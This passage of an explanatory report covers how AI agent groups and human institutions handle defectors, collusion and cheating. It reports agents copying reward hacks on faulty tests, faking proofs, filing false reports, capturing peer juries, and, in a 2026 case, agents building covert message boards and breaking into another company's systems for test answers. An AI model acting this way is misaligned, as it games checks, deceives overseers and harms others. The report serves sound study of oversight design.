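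These pairs had an unusually good excuse for colluding, because no agent could follow the rule and still approve correct work. Cahyono calls their first acceptances a reasonable adaptation. A cartel has no such excuse and may collude for the profit itself, which an operator can't remove as easily as a message limit. The experiment also used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, so it may overstate how persistent collusion usually is.

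### How cheating spreads through a network

A penalty may also come too late if other agents have already seen what the offender did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. A shortcut would pass the test, but the instructions forbade it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

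Few agents cheated when working alone. When GPT-5.6-Luna agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Changing the label on the same cheat had a large effect on how many agents copied it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Better detection did not stop the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which was nearly always labelled as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a way to cheat. Rejection was the only consequence, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would copy a teammate they had seen punished.

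Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

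Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three more rounds. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

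Agents also carried this behaviour forward in memory. Those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

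These results suggest that a group should remove an instance of cheating from its shared record as well as deal with the agent responsible. If Birch's agent shows that it can omit a supplier without consequences, expelling that agent may not stop Cedar's agent from trying the same thing.

### Expulsion by jury

Expulsion can protect a group even if the offender doesn't care about the penalty, because an expelled agent can no longer act within the group. Google DeepMind tested expulsion on agents with a recent history of cheating. In an experiment the company published in September 2026, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that a method of faking proofs spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated and a quarter reported the cheating. According to tbreak, some agents also audited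 the fake proofs and boycotted the task, all without human prompting.

The follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, published on 4 December, covered more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, most agents ran on two versions of Gemini 4. When agents could not govern themselves, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. When they could review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender that the researchers tested and sanctioned no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

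Mathematics is a favourable setting for expulsion because the agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which software can check each step. A juror could therefore get much better evidence than Alder's agent has about a missing supplier. Expulsion would be riskier with the noisier tests for collusion described in the previous section.

The system failed when a dishonest coalition controlled about half of the agents and could use the peer juries to remove honest ones. If a large group picks five jurors at random and decides by majority, a coalition with 10% of the agents controls about 1% of juries, one with 30% controls 16%, and one with 50% controls half. Increasing the jury to 15 members lowers the figure for the 30% coalition to 5%, but a coalition with half the agents still controls half the juries. Each time a coalition expels an honest agent, its share of the remaining agents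 also grows, which makes it more likely to control the next jury.

Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better than ordinary peer juries. A likely reason is that a coalition cannot gain seats on them by recruiting more of the working agents. But somebody has to appoint the jurors, and a dishonest appointer could do as much damage as a peer jury controlled by a coalition.

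Even honest jurors may make the same errors. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that agents built on the same model violate the independence assumption behind the wisdom of crowds. A jury of five copies of one model may therefore add little to a single judge.

Some groups are also reluctant to expel anyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents in a simulated fishery write their own laws as computer code, test them and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the community's chance of surviving without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, agents often drafted laws to remove members, then voted those laws down.

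The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the victim at once, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. These victims had not broken an agreement, so the result is weak evidence about how groups punish defectors. But it suggests that a group could adopt an expulsion rule more easily before it knows whom the rule will affect.

### Who controls the power to punish

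A dishonest coalition can target the reports that reach a jury as well as the jury itself. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half of the agents were "bad". Some of these had prompts telling them to win at all costs, while others had only been trained on unrelated material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent for the remaining rounds.

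The bad agents, including those with only the unrelated training, filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as these bad ones. In the fishery, the agents with the unrelated training mostly reported truthfully, probably because other agents' overfishing also harmed them. A defector's reports may therefore be reliable when the offence harms it, but unreliable when it gains from the accused agent's removal.

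Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. A small language model could check each report, but agents could keep filing false ones without penalty. Removing every agent whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings where bad agents filed many false reports. In another setting it did worse than removing agents at random, because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

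The most consistent remedy gave each agent a reliability score as a reporter, a stricter version of the beta score:

reliability = (2 + valid reports)/(3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where f is the number of false reports and k sets how heavily they count. With k = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67, falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. It needs six valid reports to recover from the first. The system adds up the scores of everyone who has reported a particular agent and checks the case only when the total reaches 0.67. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with one false report needs support from another.

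Under this rule, a false report only reduces the influence of the reporter's later reports and never removes the reporter. The rule came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Like other trust scores, however, it would be vulnerable if agents could easily take on new identities.

The last study in *Guardrails Between Agents* gave the power to punish to a dishonest organisation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten town agents among three organisations, one of which included Anchor and hosted the system. The host kept the only log, judged every report and ran the program that blocked crimes. When the host was honest, no crimes occurred in five runs.

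In five other runs, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

The alternative was a shared record that every organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if all organisations except the one responsible for it approved, and a report needed confirmation from every organisation except that of the accused. Against the same cheats, the other organisations blocked every attempted crime, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

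The researchers had expected these outcomes, which followed from the design. It was more surprising that the agents reacted so little to the dishonest host. The victims' organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They rarely tried to retaliate, and no agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation, even though the rules allowed it. Agents might have reacted later, since the runs lasted only two simulated days, but on this evidence it would be unwise to rely on them to notice or replace a corrupt enforcer.

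The case for the shared record also comes from people with a stake in it. Two of the three authors designed its protocol, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which limits selective reporting. However, the test was easier than it could have been, because the agents had no means of attacking the protocol and only one organisation cheated at a time. The approval rule also lets each organisation veto the others' actions. A dishonest member could presumably use this veto to block legitimate work, but the cheating organisation in this study never tried to.

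## Observation: human groups, online markets and deployed agents

People have dealt with defectors for far longer than AI agents have, often without a reliable outside authority. Some of their arrangements lasted for generations, while the simulated towns and markets lasted for days or rounds. But nobody controlled the conditions in the human cases, and people recorded little of what happened.

### The Maghribi traders

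In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily, known as the Maghribi traders, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo could save himself a voyage by asking a trader in Palermo to sell his goods there, but the trader could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members employed only one another as agents. None would hire an agent who had cheated another member. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat, much as the leading eight reputation rules excuse an agent that refuses to help a defector.

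*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses a formal model to explain why merchants who had lost nothing also had a reason to avoid a cheat. Suppose an agent could steal 6 from a merchant. If he expects future work worth 10 from the whole group, he gains more by staying honest. A known cheat can expect future work only from this merchant, worth perhaps 4, so he gains more by stealing. The merchant would have to offer him at least 2 more to keep him honest, so an agent with a clean record is cheaper to hire.

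The coalition therefore avoids the problem of second-order free riders, because nobody needs to punish merchants who employ cheats. But this depends on what the merchants expect of one another. If they all expect the others to keep employing the cheat, he still has 10 to lose, and no merchant has a reason to avoid him.

Nearly all the evidence about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about the traders, mostly letters. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) reports that about 15% of the letters' content concerns the conduct of other traders.

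One letter is by Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. He complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name, but the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that he had little success maintaining or extending his network. An accusation could apparently do lasting damage even after the accused had answered it.

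In another case, a merchant accused his agent in Tunisia, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him. Such debts worked like a deposit, because a trader with money in other traders' hands had more to lose by cheating. This may explain why Maghribi merchants preferred agents who were merchants too. Greif found that 71% of regular Maghribi traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in twelfth-century Genoa, where he thinks merchants relied more on courts.

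Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that the traders could take a dispute to a Jewish court and then to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many traders also had formal partnerships that fixed each partner's investment and share of the profits. Their later version, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, but argued that this web was not exclusive, had no clear membership and worked alongside the law, as similar networks did in Europe.

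Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He asked whether a court could keep a distant agent honest. In all the secondary sources his critics cited on this question, he counted only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Yaḥyā's accuser had appealed to a court several times without result, and threatened to denounce Yaḥyā to Jewish communities everywhere unless the court acted. Greif also argued that his critics had misread Abūn's letter, because the word they took to mean a court of law could mean any place where people gathered.

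Edwards and Ogilvie think the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to measure how important courts were. That is a fair objection to counting court cases, but it also makes it hard to show that courts mattered most.

Other specialists take positions in between. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, concludes that the business community's collective power helped enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 letters and argues that local clusters of traders, joined by a few bridging contacts, could have supported trade with little or no use of courts. Such a network does not need a sharp line between members and outsiders.

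The letters are good evidence that news of misconduct spread and that traders with no part in a dispute acted on it. They are weaker evidence for a closed coalition that could operate without courts. They also cannot show how often agents cheated, because when nobody questioned an agent's false price, the cheating went unrecorded.

### Shared water, forests and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups whose members could watch one another more easily. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared irrigation systems, forests, pastures and fisheries that their users had managed for a long time, some for centuries, with others that had failed or were fragile. She identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. One is that the people who monitor the resource are users or answer to the users. Another is that sanctions are graduated, with small penalties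 for first or minor offences and larger ones for serious or repeated offences.

In some Spanish irrigation systems, monitoring took the farmers almost no effort. They took water in turn, so each farmer waiting had a reason to check that the one before him stopped on time, and the farmer finishing could see whether the next one opened his gate too early. Some Japanese villages instead appointed guards for their common land, and in at least one village the guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught. This gave them a reason to patrol, but also to accuse innocent people.

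The fines in these systems were often much smaller than the gain from stealing water in a drought. They should not have worked under the earlier condition for deposits, which requires the detection rate times the penalty to at least equal the gain. Ostrom's explanation is that most users were willing to follow the rules as long as others did too. An offender who received a small fine learned that somebody had noticed, and everybody else was reassured that the rules still applied. Keeping the fine small also avoided driving out a neighbour who had made a mistake or faced an emergency.

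Mild sanctions would therefore suit a group of AI agents only if most were already inclined to cooperate. In the simulated town described earlier, small fines had little effect on Anchor, the agent instructed in its profile to create conflict.

Evidence of this kind overrepresents groups that survived, because those that collapsed early left fewer traces. Ostrom reduced this problem by including failures, and Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) found good support for most of her principles in a review of 91 studies. It is still hard to tell cause from effect, since neighbours who already trust one another may find it easier to agree on mild sanctions.

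### Paying to punish

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of punishment from the history of the group. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter had students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 units to keep or contribute to a common project. Each member received 0.4 units for every unit contributed, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. In one version, students could then spend units to punish one another, with each unit taking 3 from the target.

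No student met the same person twice, so punishing someone could not benefit the punisher later. Yet 84% punished somebody at least once, usually a person who had contributed less than average. About three quarters of the students contributed 15 units or more in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it.

Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Angry people will pay to punish even when they gain nothing, which solves the second-order free-rider problem of people leaving punishment to others. A language-model agent instructed to maximise its own points would have no such motive, so a designer would have to supply one, as Vinitsky and colleagues did by rewarding their agents for punishing.

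People sometimes punish those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a similar game played in 16 cities by groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, participants mostly punished people who had contributed less than the punisher. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed more. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18.0 units out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

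Revenge is a likely reason for punishing cooperators. Participants could not see who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was a high contributor. People punished cooperators more often where norms of civic cooperation were weaker and confidence in the rule of law was lower. A group of AI agents that lets every member punish every other runs the same risk, as some agents showed when they filed false reports to remove competitors.

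Even well-aimed punishment is wasteful at first, because it leaves both the punisher and the punished worse off. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment raised groups' earnings in the long games but not in the short ones, because in the long games people contributed more and seldom had to carry out the threat. A short experiment can therefore understate how useful sanctions would be in a lasting group.

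### Leniency for the first to confess

Cartels enforce their agreements too, and competition authorities have learned to turn members against one another. Most authorities now offer full immunity to the first company that confesses and provides evidence. Companies that cooperate later may have their fines reduced.

The price cap that the three purchasing agents agreed on earlier can serve as an example. Suppose the cap is illegal, each company would pay a fine of 10 if the authorities found out, and keeping the cap is worth 4 to each. Without leniency, a company that reports the cap would have to pay the fine itself, so none will. With leniency, Birch has to consider the chance, r, that another company will report first. By staying silent, it expects

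4 × (1 − r) − 10 × r = 4 − 14r.

Birch gets 0 if it reports at once, so it should report if r is above about 29%. It doesn't have to think betrayal is likely to have reason to report. Each company's suspicion also gives the others more reason to be suspicious.

In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*).

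The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller instead tracked how many were discovered over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should rise at first. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Discoveries in the United States followed this pattern after a 1993 reform, and Miller estimated that companies formed new cartels about 60% less often.

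Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules for AI agents. A platform could give immunity to the first agent that abandons a collusive pattern and hands over its logs, and less protection to those that do so later. It could also pay a bounty for verified reports, or run separate agents whose only task is to look for collusion.

In 2023, Banerjee proposed a rule for pricing algorithms. If one agent cuts its price first and the others cut theirs to punish it, the platform makes up the first agent's lost revenue, so the threat of a price war no longer deters price cuts. If the agents take this into account, they should all return to competitive prices at once, and the platform pays nothing. The rule assumes that the threat of punishment keeps prices high, which is disputed for the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained.

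Idowu and colleagues name several difficulties, which the table applies to the three purchasing agents.

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody is clearly responsible | All three agents settle on the same price, and none of them proposed it |
| Identities can change | Birch replaces its sanctioned agent with a slightly modified copy |
| Reports can be false | Cedar's agent accuses Alder's to get rid of a competitor |
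| Evidence is hard to check | The only evidence is the reporting agent's own summary |
| An agent may not know that it is colluding | Birch's agent learned its prices by trial and error and has nothing to confess |
| Agents can exploit the rewards | The three take turns to collude and report |
| The others can retaliate | Alder's and Cedar's agents exclude the informer from later deals |

The most serious of these seems to be that an agent may not know it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work particularly well against tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate without an explicit agreement. But an agent colluding tacitly may not know there is anything to report, unlike MAN's managers, who knew what they had agreed to.

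Authorities can also make it harder for a cartel to notice cheating. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the cartel and win the contract before the others find out. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they might make, because the announcements let them coordinate. Like the confidential supplier prices discussed earlier, these measures weaken the coalition's threats. But Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting communication between agents can also make it harder for an informer to report.

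### What ratings do in online markets

Online marketplaces test trust scores on a large scale. On eBay, buyers and sellers who are mostly strangers rate each other after a sale. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established seller offer matching batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with no record. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his established name. A seller who gives up a good name therefore loses something on every later sale, but that loss may not deter a seller who can make a large sum from one fraud.

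Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that a typical seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first bad rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Later bad ratings arrived about 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave the market, and those about to leave received more bad ratings than they had before. Some of them had probably stopped making an effort because they no longer needed their reputation, as theory predicts when players know which round is the last.

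Ratings also left out many complaints. Until 2008, an eBay seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate against a bad one by rating the buyer badly. More than 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate that about a fifth of buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied. A score based only on submitted ratings will therefore be too high if unhappy customers tend not to leave them.

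In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers' satisfaction then rose, although sellers did not leave the market any faster. Existing sellers probably behaved better because buyers could now complain without fear of retaliation. Airbnb, where hosts and guests both have reasons to complain, instead hid each review until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. A network of AI agents could easily do the same, but this would prevent only immediate retaliation, since an agent could still remember a bad rating and refuse the next deal.

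### Deposits that validators can lose

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, enforces some of its rules with deposits. Its validators, the computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, must each deposit at least 32 ether, the blockchain's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks or votes, the signatures prove the breach, because only the holder of its secret key could have made both. Once another validator includes this proof in a block, the network takes part of the offender's deposit and removes the offender as a validator, a penalty called slashing.

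An isolated breach is fairly cheap, but the penalty grows if many validators commit one at about the same time. The additional share of the deposit that each offender loses is roughly

3 × (deposits of all validators slashed within about five weeks)/(all deposits).

When validators break the rules at the same time, each loses a further 3% of its deposit if the group holds 1% of all deposits, and its whole deposit if the group holds a third. The rule treats simultaneous breaches as a sign of a coordinated attack, so nobody has to prove that the offenders had an agreement. The same penalties would apply if a shared software fault caused the breaches, which gives operators a reason to run different software.

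Ethereum slashed fewer than 500 validators between December 2020, when this system started, and the end of 2024, by which time there were more than a million. Many of the cases seem to have been accidents. A common mistake is running a backup copy of a validator while the original is still working, so that both sign with the same key. In February 2021 the company Staked lost part of the deposits for 75 validators after a technical fault. The evidence in such cases proves what the validator signed but doesn't show why. AI agents that share an identity with their own copies could be penalised by accident in the same way.

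Strong deterrence could explain the small number of breaches, but honest validators may also have had little to gain from signing twice. The network can slash a validator only for a breach that signatures prove. It does not penalise a block producer that reorders transactions for its own profit, although this harms other users. Birch's missing supplier is a similar breach, because no pair of signatures would reveal it.

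### What people cannot easily leave behind

Several restraints on people in these examples may be missing for an AI agent. Abūn depended on trade for his living, and he could not become somebody else because his name, birthplace and relatives identified him as a Maghribi. His letters suggest that he felt the loss of his good name as well as of business. An agent can produce an apology without feeling shame, and its owner can delete its memory or replace it at any time.

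Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrates the danger of unpunished defection with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, some because their captains fear a fine, while ten carry on and return with full holds. If nothing happens to the ten, fewer captains will turn back next time. Bariach argues that AI agents don't yet have fines or reputations to prevent this.

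The company that owns an agent has money, a legal identity and customers to lose. So the human evidence probably applies better to owners than to their agents, provided that others can trace an agent's conduct to its owner.

### Registries and standing for AI agents

According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, widely used standards and products for agents, such as the Agent2Agent protocol and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that party had the authority to give the permission. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and a way to revoke the agent's authority to act.

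ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2025, creates public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. The standard acknowledges that Sybil identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and leaves others to decide which reviewers to trust. The number of agents in such a registry is a poor measure of its success, because one company can register thousands that never do business. It would be more useful to know how often clients refuse an agent because of its record, and whether agents with poor records return under new names.

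*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an agent's reputation from signed digital certificates. After a sale, a marketplace would issue the seller's agent a certificate confirming that the agent had delivered as agreed. The agent would show it to later buyers, who could check the signature and decide whether they trusted the marketplace. Regulators could revoke certificates, exclude agents that broke the rules and perhaps make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

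The weak point is that the agent holds its own record. If Birch's agent received a certificate for a broken promise, it would not show that certificate to buyers. Buyers would have to check a public list of revoked certificates or ask for a complete history from a party the agent does not control. An agent could also deal only through marketplaces that rarely revoke certificates.

An agent's reputation in one market may also fail to carry over to another. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes across platforms. An agent expelled from one platform could then keep operating on another, much as an accused trader might have kept trading at a port if his letters arrived before news of the accusation.

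Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's standing in three steps.

1. **Soft exclusion.** The agent can still work, but only with a limited set of partners or in a separate pool, and under closer supervision.
2. **Hard exclusion.** The platform removes the agent for a fixed time or number of interactions.
3. **Permanent exclusion.** The platform bars agents that commit serious or repeated violations.

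A platform could also take away particular abilities, such as private messaging, shared memory or access to certain tools. Idowu and colleagues recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence as well, so that a weak warning leads only to closer scrutiny.

Soft exclusion would help with tests like the earlier one, which flagged slightly more honest agents than defectors. The flagged honest agents would lose some business while the platform checked them independently, and most could then return.

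The proposal gives less detail on how an agent regains its standing. The temporary stages end by themselves, but time alone is weak evidence that an agent has changed, especially if its owner has kept the same model and instructions. A platform could instead limit the size of the agent's tasks, as suggested earlier for trust scores, and raise the limit as the agent keeps its promises.

### Coordination that nobody planned

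In 2026, AI agents from two companies formed groups that their operators had not intended. In one case, OpenAI agents were supposed to take a security test separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. They shared methods and broke into another company's systems to get the answers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, some reasoned that they should carry on because other agents were doing so. OpenAI cleared their message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually recreated it. In the other case, copies of an Anthropic model in different test runs coordinated through public code repositories.

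These groups had no formal agreement, and there is no sign that they punished anyone for leaving. They probably had no need to, because an agent that wanted the test answers lost little by sharing what it had found. Baronchelli argues in *AI* that the agents needed only an objective, useful abilities, openings in their environment and a way to pass on information. Members of a cartel are tempted to undercut one another, and leniency exploits that temptation. These agents had no such temptation, so an operator would have to make reporting worth more to an agent than the answers. Closing the channel through which the agents share information helps only as long as they cannot find another.

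No agent is known to have reported the others. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it were not typical. In Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematical proofs, where any agent could come across the cheating, about a quarter of the agents reported it. For the message board tests, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse, so the case is poor evidence of how quickly an operator would normally notice such a group.

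Training may have made the agents too willing to follow one another. OpenAI believes teaching agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the messages may also have spread a sense of belonging to a group, though nobody has established this. Training agents to be less trusting also carries risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business. These behaviours disappeared after Anthropic removed that training.

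The legal response to the OpenAI case has targeted the company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues note that courts usually settle such questions slowly and after the harm has occurred. But a court can impose a penalty that would still apply if the agents were replaced.
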